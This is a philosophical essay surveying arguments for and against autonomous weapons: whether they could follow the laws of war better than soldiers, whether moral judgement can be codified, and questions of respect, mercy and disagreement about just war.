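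Arkin himself objects to the idea. He thinks that a moral machine must at least be able to justify its choices and that its operator must be able to predict them, but a trained network may meet neither requirement. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they make up rationalisations afterwards when pressed for reasons. This seems a fair description of people, but a commander still has to know what the weapon will do before she launches it. And if the machine's explanation is a rationalisation, investigators will not learn from it why the machine fired.

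### At least as well as soldiers

Heller argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon would break the laws of war no more often than human soldiers would in the same situation. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon meets this standard.

Heller thinks that autonomous weapons may outperform soldiers at sea and in the air in the near future, but that they may take decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, or may never be suitable for it. He bases this on his reading of the laws of war, arguing that most of their categories depend on things one can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends to do, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. A machine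 can in principle learn to recognise such signs, and at sea they may be nearly all it needs.

In a city, fighters may not wear uniforms, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether someone is doing so can depend on what they intend. Heller gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns near a soldier, and concedes that such a case needs human judgment. Cities also have more civilians, so almost every attack requires a judgment about proportionality. Soldiers may behave worse in cities than at sea, but the machine's disadvantage relative to them could easily be larger in cities.

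Howard would also judge each weapon by its task. The British Brimstone missile can search a set area for targets by itself, and he thinks that to do this it needs only to distinguish types of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would need far more. One difficulty is that situations change during a mission. If a convoy drives out of the desert into a market town, a weapon that passed its tests in the desert has to detect that it has left the desert.

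It also matters which humans we compare the weapon with. Howard takes the average soldier as the standard. But if an army could send an experienced drone crew instead, it should not get credit for a weapon that merely behaves better than frightened infantry. The international lawyer Marta Bo, one of Heller's critics, argues that armies mostly combine people and machines, so the important question is how such teams perform. Heller agrees that this needs study but points out that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He wants people in the loop only where we can't trust the weapon.

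Heller says a weapon may be used *only* if it passes the comparison, which leaves room for other conditions, but in practice he doesn't think there are many. He asks what the moral argument against using an autonomous weapon could be if it would kill fewer civilians. He replies to those who still object that they would be accepting more civilian deaths so that people do the killing.

### Riesen's case for a duty

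Erich Riesen thinks that states have strong reasons to develop autonomous weapons even if the weapons are no better than people at obeying the law. His article on the Blog of the APA, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from a principle that the philosopher Bradley Strawser used to defend remotely piloted drones, that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He thinks a state should use an autonomous weapon if it spares soldiers these risks and matches the average performance of weapons with a person in the loop.

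Drones already protect their pilots from being shot, so much of the case for moving to autonomous weapons rests on easing the burden of guilt. Riesen imagines a strike that will kill three civilians, decided either by a single commander or by the vote of a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders. Suppose the strike turns out to be wrong. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks that guilt, like pain, becomes disproportionately worse as it is concentrated in one person. For example, if its badness grew with the square of the amount, eleven units of guilt would count as 121 on one commander but as only eleven in total when shared equally among the panel's eleven members. He argues that autonomous weapons would similarly spread the guilt among designers, companies, governments and the bodies that set the rules, instead of leaving it with a twenty-year-old.

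Guilt may not divide up among the people involved, though it is appealing to think that those who build and order the weapons should carry more of it. If eleven people plan a murder together, each of them is fully guilty of it. Spreading the responsibility may also make people more willing to launch. Riesen is right that this can't affect how the weapon behaves, but it can affect the people who decide where to send it. Filler's "moral car wash" refers to the same danger.

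Riesen also argues that robots could reduce harm to the people they are used against. Armies often use lethal force because less violent methods would endanger their own soldiers. Robots have no welfare to protect, so an army could put them at greater risk, require more certainty about targets, and have them use nonlethal weapons where possible. He mentions the engineer John Canning's hope for a "dream machine" that would destroy weapons instead of people, so that a frightened householder with a rifle would lose the rifle but survive. Riesen acknowledges that this argument works equally well for remote-controlled machines. On its own it gives no reason to remove the operator, but combined with the benefits to soldiers it could justify doing so. He claims only that anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons must now offer reasons that outweigh these, not that armies should use them all things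 considered.

### Whether good judgment needs emotion

Arkin counts a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage, but many critics think it is the machine's main flaw. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer, argued on the Red Cross's blog in February 2025 that people need emotions to reason well about right and wrong. In her view, empathy and caution help people notice what matters in an unfamiliar situation and restrain violence. She accepts that fear and anger lead to atrocities, but she thinks the remedy is to protect what humanity remains on the battlefield. She would let armies use AI to support human decisions.

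Heller replies that compassion can't prevent killing by mistake, because a soldier who thinks she is shooting at an enemy has no reason to pity a civilian. He says such mistakes are by far the most common way that civilians die in combat. Compassion also has little chance to work at a distance, as with his bomber crew. And if we count the civilians whom compassion saves, we should also count those whom soldiers murder out of rage. Heller is fairly sure that the second group is larger.

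The point about distance is less convincing for drones. Heller says that their operators see people as little more than smudges on a screen. Howard, who is also sympathetic to autonomous weapons, says that operators often watch a target for hours, get to know his wife and children, and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress. If Howard is right, drone operators still have the opportunity for compassion despite the distance.

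Heller's reply about mistakes also leaves out caution. A soldier who dreads killing a child may look again before she fires, and that can prevent a mistake. Arkin would say that his certainty threshold serves the same purpose without the dread. His group demonstrated a way of "incorporating guilt within an autonomous robot", and a mechanism can play the role of guilt without the robot feeling guilty. Such substitutes can help when the software registers uncertainty, but they do nothing when it assigns high confidence to a wrong judgement. A soldier might feel uneasy about the same scene before she could say why. How often this unease saves anyone is an empirical question. Whether killing requires real feeling even when the substitute works perfectly is a separate question, because it concerns reasons rather than conduct.

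Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgment could not resist an immoral order. Heller answers that engineers could program a weapon so that no operator or commander could make it attack anyone it classified as a civilian. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out unlawful orders than to disobey them. He may be right about soldiers, but his solution needs a stricter safeguard than Arkin's governor, which two people can override. It also relies on the classification, so a government that wants to kill civilians doesn't have to override the rule if it can change which people count as fighters.

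Heller also considers mercy towards enemies whom one may lawfully kill. Besides citing the sergeant's complaint at Anzio, he argues that nobody can know what a spared enemy will do later, and that an army whose soldiers often held their fire would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending its country against an aggressor. Shany (2025), by contrast, worries in *Programmed to Obey* that strict compliance with the laws of war might itself make autonomous weapons incompatible with the humanitarian spirit behind those laws. Heller admits that the law authorises at least as much violence as it restrains, but he thinks every other way of restraining war is worse. A partial solution would be to give the weapon stricter orders than the law requires, such as never to attack soldiers who are asleep. That would save some of the people whom mercy saves, but not those whose case the commander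 had not thought of.

### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz seem to pose the most serious challenge to Arkin's view. They agree that rage and fear cause atrocities, but they argue that people have also committed some of the worst ones calmly, as part of a system. They think autonomous weapons are more likely to speed up this kind of killing than to prevent it.

Renic and Schwarz give several examples. In the Boer War, the British swept the countryside in organised drives, like a shooting party, and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded and captured. In Vietnam, the American military under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy bodies, which gave units a reason to kill anyone they suspected. Soldiers came to treat anyone in loose black clothes or a conical hat as a potential enemy. More recently, American drone strikes at first targeted confirmed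 terrorist leaders, but the standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps as the extreme case, but they say explicitly that they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide.

Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people take part in such killing by using the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral restraint. *Authorisation* lets people feel that somebody higher up has already dealt with the moral question. *Routinisation* breaks the work into small tasks, so that each person concentrates on doing a task well and has no occasion to ask what it is for. *Dehumanisation* makes people see the victims as less than human. Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons encourage all three, because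 operators defer to a computer that seems more reliable than their own judgement, programmers, analysts and commanders share the work of killing, and the target becomes a pattern in the data.

This history does not straightforwardly favour human soldiers, since emotions did not stop the people who carried out these policies. Renic and Schwarz concede that humans are not a reliable safeguard, but they object that a machine lacks even the capacity to recognise that it should stop. For someone who cares about results, it also matters how often soldiers have used that capacity.

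But the history does show a gap in Arkin's argument. Suppose a weapon with his governor had been used in Vietnam, with a perception system trained to label people in loose black clothes as enemy fighters. It would have prevented a massacre by soldiers enraged at the loss of a friend, if the villagers did not match the label. It would also have consistently killed farmers in black clothes, even an old man who was obviously no threat. An autonomous weapon can therefore reduce the crimes that soldiers commit against their orders while increasing the harm from bad orders, and which effect is larger depends on the army that uses it.

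*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a later article by Schwarz and Renic (2025), responds directly to Heller's work. Heller quotes their complaint that he treats human soldiers as "not merely flawed, but irredeemably so", and replies that they offer no evidence that training can remove the biases and fears that distort soldiers' decisions in combat. He also says they never explain why machines with no idea of the value of life would make war more violent. The second objection is not quite fair to their earlier article, which offers Kelman's three processes as an explanation. A fairer criticism is that they have not shown how strong the effect would be, or that it would outweigh the lives that better targeting might save.

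Heller describes his view as a prediction that could prove false. If autonomous weapons never comply with the law better than soldiers, he says, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He thinks his critics have no comparable test, because they assume from the start that war between humans will be more humane.

### What the comparison would take

This argument establishes that a machine could follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, and that wherever it did, replacing the soldiers would not lead to more violations. Accepting it does not require believing that machines can be good. Evidence is needed to determine whether any actual weapon would comply as well as soldiers in a particular situation. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, said that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and human soldiers was "completely absent" from the debate. They used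 two scenarios about distinction to sketch such research, and concluded that machines would eventually do better in at least some combat situations.

Comparing machines with soldiers requires error rates for both in the same situation. Bo points out that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and without them it is hard to say what error rate a machine has to beat. The machine's rate is easier to measure, but doing so can still take many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in a thousand attacks would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the testing might have to be repeated for an updated version.

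Those trials also have to resemble the war. Bo doubts that we can learn much about a machine's performance in new circumstances from its accuracy on a sample of data, particularly in something as unpredictable as armed conflict. Heller replies that training soldiers has the same problem, but that machines can be trained in far more situations and, because they will not feel the fear of death in battle, nobody has to recreate it in training. This is a good reply about fear, but a soldier who has never seen a wedding convoy in a particular valley still knows what a wedding is, and a machine may lack that understanding. An enemy who learns what the sensors detect can also change his appearance, so that earlier tests no longer apply.

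Howard suggests using the reviews already required by Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions (the source of the campaign group's name), in which states check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Experts would specify what each type of autonomous weapon must be able to do, and developers would show in realistic tests that their weapon can do it, without revealing how it works. Howard admits that existing reviews are sometimes perfunctory and that only a few states have certified that they carry them out regularly. He would still leave certification to each state, so the state that wants to use the weapon, which Heller says bears the burden of proof, would also decide whether it had met that burden.

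## The view that machines cannot meet the moral demands of killing

Some philosophers would object to using an autonomous weapon even if it passed honest tests and broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that no machine can exercise moral judgement or kill for the right reasons. They wanted objections that no engineer could remove, whereas critics often point to faults in existing technology that may disappear, such as poor target recognition. Many of these critics' complaints would also apply equally to driverless cars. Other writers object that killing by machine disrespects the person killed, or that a machine built to follow the law would never show mercy.

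### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, sets out the argument about judgement on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down in full as rules that take no further judgement to apply.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
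3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

A conclusion about war also requires the premise that whoever or whatever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement.

The second premise comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Suppose an army programs its robot sentry never to shoot at people carrying a stretcher. An enemy squad then advances behind a stretcher while firing, so the army adds "unless they are shooting". The next night a stretcher-bearer fires a flare pistol to call for a doctor. A sensible human sentry would see at once what each case calls for. On McDowell's view, the army could keep adding exceptions to the rule and never cover every case.

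Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement. The argument doesn't depend on a claim that strong. Purves and colleagues point out that John Stuart Mill, who believed in a supreme moral principle, also thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Many modern defenders of moral rules say that it takes judgement even to see which rule applies.

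Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a similar complaint about Arkin's ethical governor. He calls ethics "a realm of meanings". A rule may separate murder from lawful killing, but in his view it doesn't capture why murder is a great evil, which depends on a whole network of moral and emotional responses. He also rejects the idea that a weapon could refer hard cases to a person. To notice that a case is hard, he says, the weapon would have to understand what is at stake, which is as difficult as judging the case. This seems right about hard cases that look easy. An army could avoid this problem with a crude rule, such as "ask whenever anyone is within 200 metres", but the weapon would then lose much of the speed and independence that made it attractive.

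MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that law and morality resemble automata in their structure, and that because automata can be free of human biases, we should automate making and enforcing law as much as possible. He says that sending a robot into battle is not very different from sending a soldier, since in both cases we deputise an agent we don't directly control. The comparison is right about control, but it doesn't help with the case of the stretcher, because an army that sends a soldier counts on her to fill in what her orders left out.

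### Systems that learn from examples

The first premise looks weaker than the second. Danaher objects that nobody has to write rules for a system that learns from examples, as Howard's machines would. He adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain onto a computer, also without having to state any principles.

Whether the argument also applies to machines that learn depends on what "codifiable" means. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, which Robillard's office of clerks could work through by hand. So a trained network is still a code, though nobody could read it as a set of moral principles.

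If the second premise means that no code of any kind could match moral judgement, it rules out learned systems too, but McDowell's cases don't support so broad a claim. They suggest only that people cannot state rules in words that cover every situation, and some enormous calculation might still cover them all. If the premise means only that people cannot state the rules, it is plausible, but then the first premise is false, because a trained system doesn't need anyone to state them. The argument is therefore much stronger against Arkin's hand-written prohibitions than against a trained network.

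Purves and his co-authors support the bolder claim by citing Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that a list of discrete instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. They say that if Dreyfus is right, his argument applies to every future machine. Danaher replies that he wouldn't bet his life on moral judgement being uncodifiable, and that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproven. Both sides could be correct, because an argument can apply to all possible machines if it is sound and still give us little reason to think it is sound.

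A machine that escapes the argument may still lack good judgement. A network might learn from ten thousand stretchers and still misread the flare. Jenkins and Purves (2016), two of the three people who made the codifiability argument, are less worried about this than one would expect. In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to Sparrow, they say that recent advances have made concerns about machine "understanding" moot, and mention AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which plays the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Both beat human champions, whether or not they understood what they were doing. But Go and quiz shows have scores that show how well a program did, while there is no agreed score for decisions about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

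### A choice that no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, look for a limit in mathematics instead. They start from the trolley problem, in which somebody sets a switch that determines which group of people a runaway trolley will hit. In their version, an engineer with a criminal past has written new software for the switch and handed over the complete source code. A robot guard has to decide whether to let her go. It should release her if no signal could ever make the software send a train onto the track where people are working, and keep her in custody otherwise.

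One of the two choices is clearly right. The robot has all the relevant information, and nothing happens by chance. Yet no program can make the right choice for every piece of software the engineer might have written.

The proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing made famous in 1936. Suppose there were a program H that could always tell whether any program B, given any input y, would eventually stop or run forever. Somebody could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program B as its input and does the following:

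D(B) runs forever if H answers that B stops when given its own text

D(B) stops if H answers that B does not stop when given its own text

When D runs on its own text, it stops only if H output that it wouldn't, and runs forever only if H output that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no program can always be correct.

This applies to the guard because the engineer could write switch software based on any program B and input y. For each incoming signal, the software runs B on y for as many steps as the signal is long, and sends the train at the workers only if B stops within those steps. The software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous for some signal if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

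Englert and colleagues also give a military example, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles that travel in convoys. The vehicles have begun to crash, killing hundreds. The army's drones land on suspicious vehicles, read their programs, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. Whatever software the drones run, some possible vehicle program will lead them to kill wrongly, spare a convoy they should have stopped, or never reach a decision.

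The theorem gives us no reason to prefer soldiers to machines, and the paper deliberately makes no claim about whether a human guard would do better. If she followed a fixed method that someone could write down, she would in effect be running a program and would fail where it fails. To escape the limit, she would need an insight that no computer could imitate, and nobody has shown that people have one. Even if they do, a soldier with an hour to read a million lines of code will probably do worse than a machine.

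The theorem is also less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but not the checking of a particular one. Real computers have limited memory, so in theory a checker could go through every state they can be in, although this would usually take impractically long. Englert and his co-authors concede that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare or artificial. They recommend that makers of such systems supply a computer-checkable proof that the software does what it should. A robot guard could require such a proof from the engineer. It would then never release a guilty engineer, but it might detain an innocent one who couldn't produce a proof.

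This construction gives little support to the codifiability argument, because its moral rule, "release her if the software is safe", fits in one sentence. The difficulty is that the robot can't always find out whether the software is safe. Purves and his co-authors would call this an empirical mistake, a failure to detect a relevant fact. They distinguish it from a moral mistake, a failure to judge correctly, and from a practical mistake, such as firing too late.

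Purves and his co-authors accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and misreads the scene, so she picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, while a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so only 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, she would hit fifteen more wrong targets than the machine, and it is hard to believe that her better judgement makes up for them. Purves and his co-authors take this objection seriously, and mainly reply that killing well takes more than hitting the right targets.

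### The soldier who hates

Many writers in the just war tradition, going back to Augustine, have held that people must fight with the right intention. Purves and colleagues apply this to individual acts of killing. A soldier should shoot an enemy because the enemy is a threat in a just war, not because she enjoys killing. Purves and colleagues argue that acting for a reason requires something like a belief or an attitude towards that reason, which machines lack. A machine may do exactly what the moral reasons support, but it can't do so *because* of them, so its killing always lacks something that a good soldier's has.

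They test this with the example of a racist soldier. Such a soldier might have always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group, and volunteered when his country entered a just war against a state where many of them live. He fires only at lawful targets and only when ordered, and he kills the same people a decent soldier would have killed in his place. Most of us would still think something was badly wrong, and if so, the reasons for a killing matter as well as its results.

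It isn't obvious what this shows about machines. Part of our unease surely comes from expecting that a man like this will eventually shoot a prisoner when nobody is looking. If we stipulate that he never will, we may still think he is a terrible person without thinking that any of his shots was wrong. A machine has no character to condemn, and it doesn't kill for a bad reason, as the soldier does, because it has no reason at all.

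Purves and his co-authors therefore also consider a much closer match to an autonomous weapon, a sociopath who feels nothing for his victims either way and is unmoved by moral reasons. They admit that armies inevitably recruit some people like this, but say that a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight would be very different. In their view, using autonomous weapons is like adopting that policy. It is natural not to want to serve next to a sociopath, but this reluctance is again partly a fear of what he might do, and an army can test a machine far more thoroughly than it can test a recruit.

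*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (Young, 2022) uses the example of the racist soldier to counter the argument. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons. Young thinks this makes the weapon morally preferable to regular troops, and that reasons for acting alone would favour human troops only if they were ideal.

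That conclusion depends on how much worse a bad reason is than none. Say that a killing done for the right reason is better by an amount *a* than one done for no reason, that a killing done for a bad reason is worse by *b*, and that soldiers act for the right reason in a proportion *p* of cases and for a bad one in the rest. Judged by reasons alone, soldiers are then preferable whenever

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

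If nine killings in ten are done for good reasons, the machine is preferable only if a hateful motive makes a killing worse by more than nine times as much as a good motive makes it better. One might well believe this. It would be odd to think that a kind motive makes killing somebody much better, so *a*, the value a good motive adds, is probably small.

Another reply is that a weapon's behaviour expresses the reasons of whoever launched it. If Heller is right that the weapon decides nothing, we should ask about the commander's reasons, which may be excellent or hateful. Young considers the possibility that weapons carry their commanders' reasons and denies that it favours using soldiers, even ideal ones. The right-reasons argument loses much of its force if we think of the weapon as carrying out someone else's choice rather than making its own.

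The argument may also apply too broadly. A driverless car that has to swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five doesn't act for moral reasons either. Purves and his co-authors hoped to avoid condemning such cars, but they accept that every sound objection to autonomous weapons may also apply to peaceful machines.

### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow tries to base the objection on what we owe the enemy. He begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him *as* a person. On this view, distinction does more than reduce deaths. A soldier who spares a farmer and shoots at the gunner beside him responds to something about each of them, and so has a relationship with both, however hostile. When an autonomous weapon picks out the gunner, nobody has that relationship with him, because nobody has decided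 that he in particular should die. This seems profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow himself sees the difficulty, which is much the same as Heller's. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it seems more natural to treat it as a tool an officer uses to kill, and then the relationship that matters is between the officer and the gunner. The officer doesn't know who the gunner is, but people who fire cruise missiles or lay mines don't know who their targets are either. If respect is possible in these cases, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon rules it out.

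Sparrow therefore falls back on a weaker argument, that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. Sparrow thinks that in our society, sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". As evidence, he cites a survey that found widespread hostility to robots killing people. He concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons as evil in themselves.

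A survey seems a weak foundation for this objection. People may dislike killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, or because they have seen *The Terminator*, and neither has much to do with respect. Conventions also change, and the objection would fade if the public got used to autonomous weapons as it got used to bombers. Sparrow admits that the case is weaker than critics would like, but he compares the campaign for a ban with the one against chemical weapons, whose supporters also had to argue for years before most people came to see those weapons as evil in themselves.

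Jenkins and Purves reply that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory", so if autonomous weapons express disrespect, accepted ones do too. Sparrow had partly anticipated this, noting that the comparison might make people more uneasy about landmines and long-range killing. Jenkins and Purves also argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and machines would kill fewer civilians, then using the machines is compatible with respect. This is persuasive about respect for the civilians, but it doesn't quite answer Sparrow, who objected on behalf of the gunner.

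Purves and Jenkins, with Michael Skerker, later proposed a respect-based objection, in which soldiers on both sides are parties to an unwritten "martial contract". Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. Commanders who send a machine break this contract. On this view, the machine wrongs the gunner even though he is a lawful target, while a human-guided missile would not wrong him in this way. But no soldier has signed such a contract, so its terms are open to dispute. A conscript who expected to surrender at the first opportunity might accept a clause allowing machines if they were better than frightened infantry at noticing a white flag.

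Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and other critics object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, because a machine can't recognise its victim's humanity and so treats him as an object. MacIntosh argues against Heyns that using these weapons would be morally appropriate in many conditions. Heller accuses the critics, who call the weapons *mala in se* (evil in themselves), of idealising human killing, and heads his discussion "Humans as *bonum in se*" (good in themselves). He doubts that anyone dies with more dignity because a person fired the shot. Sparrow acknowledges that the laws of war already allow soldiers to kill in ways that leave the enemy burned or bleeding to death in the mud.

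Schwarz and Renic answer that no critic they know of relies on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. They object to a machine taking over a role that people had always assumed would rest on human judgement. Heller also cites the precedent of "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area to find out whether an enemy is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that soldiers who do this still understand what a human being is and what it means to kill one. They add that the laws of war were made by flawed people for flawed people, and presuppose somebody who can grasp the meaning of what those laws govern.

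This is a better argument than the one Heller attacks, because evidence of human cruelty doesn't refute it, just as a bad judge is no reason to abolish judges. But it leaves open how much of the role has to survive. Heller would say that the commander still fills it. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a system in advance involves enough judgement, since nobody can know exactly what it will attack. Requiring such foreknowledge would also count against reconnaissance by fire. The commander would meet a requirement to understand what killing means, so Schwarz and Renic need to show that she must exercise this understanding at the moment of each death. For this they mostly appeal to what people have taken for granted until now.

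### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't fire at an enemy soldier he had in his sights, who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was a fellow creature, not a "Fascist". Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky take this story from Walzer, who tells it alongside the one about Anzio, and base an argument on it. They grant nearly everything Arkin and Heller want, assuming that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as soldiers.

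Their starting point is that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill lawful targets but never oblige them to. The law is a compromise with terrible circumstances that relies on people not using all the violence it allows. As they picture it, an autonomous weapon attacks every target it lawfully can. An army of such weapons could therefore comply with every rule and still kill many people whom soldiers would have spared. Heyns similarly said that autonomous weapons leave no room for moments when somebody thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful".

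Shany and Shereshevsky argue from choice rather than from compassion, the more familiar ground. A soldier can always decide not to pull the trigger, even on a whim. They think this matters for the dignity of both sides, because the attacker remains the author of her actions and her target can hope to be spared. Once a machine has been sent to attack, they say, neither person can reasonably believe that the outcome will change.

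Not every autonomous weapon would be designed to attack every target it is permitted to attack. Arkin's governor fires only if an order requires it to, so commanders decide how much of the permitted violence to use. Using it still removes the chance of a change of heart at the last moment. Shany and Shereshevsky consider a machine that imitates human restraint. They accept that it would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one and point out that its mercy would still follow a script.

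If an engineer added a random number generator so that the weapon spared one lawful target in a hundred, no one could predict what would happen to the man with the trousers, and he would have some reason to hope. Yet this wouldn't be mercy, and it is hard to see how it would restore anybody's dignity, so an open future is not enough. We seem to value Orwell's choice because he saw something in the man and responded to it, which brings us back to acting for reasons.

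A soldier who is free to spare an enemy is also free to murder one. An enemy who is surrendering would much prefer a machine that settled his fate in advance, provided that it recognised the surrender. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that anger and cruelty pose a problem for arguments from compassion. They hope to avoid this problem by relying on choice, but people also choose to be cruel.

Even so, part of the argument still holds. If soldiers spare many lawful targets, a comparison that counts only violations of the law will miss the additional deaths caused by replacing them with machines. That would be a reason to count enemy soldiers killed unnecessarily as well as civilians killed unlawfully.

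### If machines killed fewer civilians

The two sides' real disagreement is over Heller's question of whether any of these objections would stand if the weapons killed fewer civilians. "Stand" can mean that an objection still counts for something, or that it still settles the matter.

Sparrow thinks his objection would still justify a ban. It concerns what the use of these weapons expresses, so a ban need not wait for evidence of how well they perform. He also rejects the idea that the weapons need only do better than human soldiers. If one unit wrongly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, it's no defence that other units kill three, because soldiers should kill none. Some civilians might prefer to have robots rather than soldiers fighting around them. Sparrow replies that an army does not obtain people's consent by giving them a choice between two threats to their lives. That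 is fair, but their preference is still evidence about which threat is worse.

Schwarz and Renic also answer yes. They argue that technical effectiveness is not the only standard for judging war. They also doubt the supposition itself, because they expect war with these weapons to be less humane.

Heller rejects this view, and Jenkins and Purves reject the objection about respect. Young thinks saving lives could justify choosing an autonomous weapon even over ideal troops. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, Arkin says he does not favour autonomous weapons as such, but he calls the present toll of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks technology must be used to reduce it.

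The hardest problem for those who insist that a human do the killing is that sparing the target disrespect can endanger other people. Suppose an army could attack a gunner with a machine that is less likely than a soldier to kill civilians in the next street. On this view, being killed by a machine disrespects the gunner, but he may die either way. Sending a soldier for his sake asks the civilians to accept a greater risk, though they never agreed to fight.

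Several critics take a middle position for roughly this reason. Purves and colleagues regard their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons can outweigh. They discuss a landmine fitted with sensors so that it explodes under soldiers but not under children. Unlike the old mine, it chooses its victims, and it does so without the right reasons, so it faces a serious objection that the old mine does not. They still accept that it would be better at sparing civilians, and that this must count in the overall judgement. Shany and Shereshevsky likewise say that their argument could be overridden if machines dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced the harm. A commander who expects a machine to kill six civilians where her soldiers would kill ten would have to decide for herself whether that improvement is dramatic enough.

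## Whether humans agree on what a machine should do

A commander and her deputy may disagree about whether six deaths instead of ten is a dramatic improvement, and more information won't always resolve the disagreement. If the target is a warehouse, they may disagree about the facts, such as whether a family lives upstairs. Even if they agree about the family, they may disagree about weighing, meaning how much harm to the family the warehouse would justify. They may also disagree about principle, such as whether an army may attack the clerks who keep the stock. Better sensors can settle whether a family lives upstairs, but not disagreements about weighing or principle. The argument that the moral difficulty is human therefore depends on those disagreements being common and large enough to matter.

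Real disagreements tend to mix questions of fact with questions of principle. In September 2024, Israel blew up thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Walzer called this "an act of terrorism" because he thought it ignored the distinction between combatants and civilians. Yakobson and Gat (2024), in *Israel's Pager Attack and Just War Theory*, reply that it was about as targeted as an attack on guerrillas living among civilians can be. Counting the injured can help establish how many bystanders the explosions endangered, but it can't settle whether a member of an armed group is still a fighter while he is out buying vegetables, which is a question of principle.

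### Soldiers on the wrong side

Philosophers disagree about whether a soldier does wrong simply by fighting for a side that should not be at war. The traditional theory has one set of principles for going to war and another for fighting it. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, quotes Walzer's view that the two are "logically independent", so an army can fight an unjust war strictly by the rules. On this view, soldiers on both sides have the same permissions and prohibitions, whoever started the war. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. Walzer's reason is that people lose their protection against being killed when they threaten others' lives, and soldiers on both sides do that.

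Jeff McMahan denies that soldiers on opposing sides are morally equal. If a burglar breaks into a house and points a gun at the owner, she becomes a threat to him when she raises her own gun, but she does not lose her right to live. McMahan thinks a soldier who fights without a just cause is in much the same position as the burglar, and may not kill the people who are defending themselves against him, even if he treats prisoners well and never harms a civilian.

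McMahan points out that the doctrine is only that the injustice of a war is not, on its own, a reason to think a soldier acts wrongly. Someone who accepts it can still condemn the racist soldier, whichever side he fights for.

Now suppose one country invades another and both armies use identical munitions. The defenders' munition detects an invading rifleman. Walzer would let it attack because the rifleman is an enemy soldier, whether he was conscripted or volunteered. McMahan would usually let it attack too, because the rifleman is taking part in a wrongful invasion. But McMahan also considers how responsible the rifleman is for the threat he poses, which could be a reason to spare a deceived conscript if the defenders could do so with little sacrifice.

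The invaders' munition then finds a rifleman defending his village. Walzer would let it attack him too, but McMahan would have it hold fire, probably until the war ended. No invading army would buy such a munition. Its builders could program it to attack only in just wars, but someone would have to specify which wars are just, and governments nearly always believe their own are.

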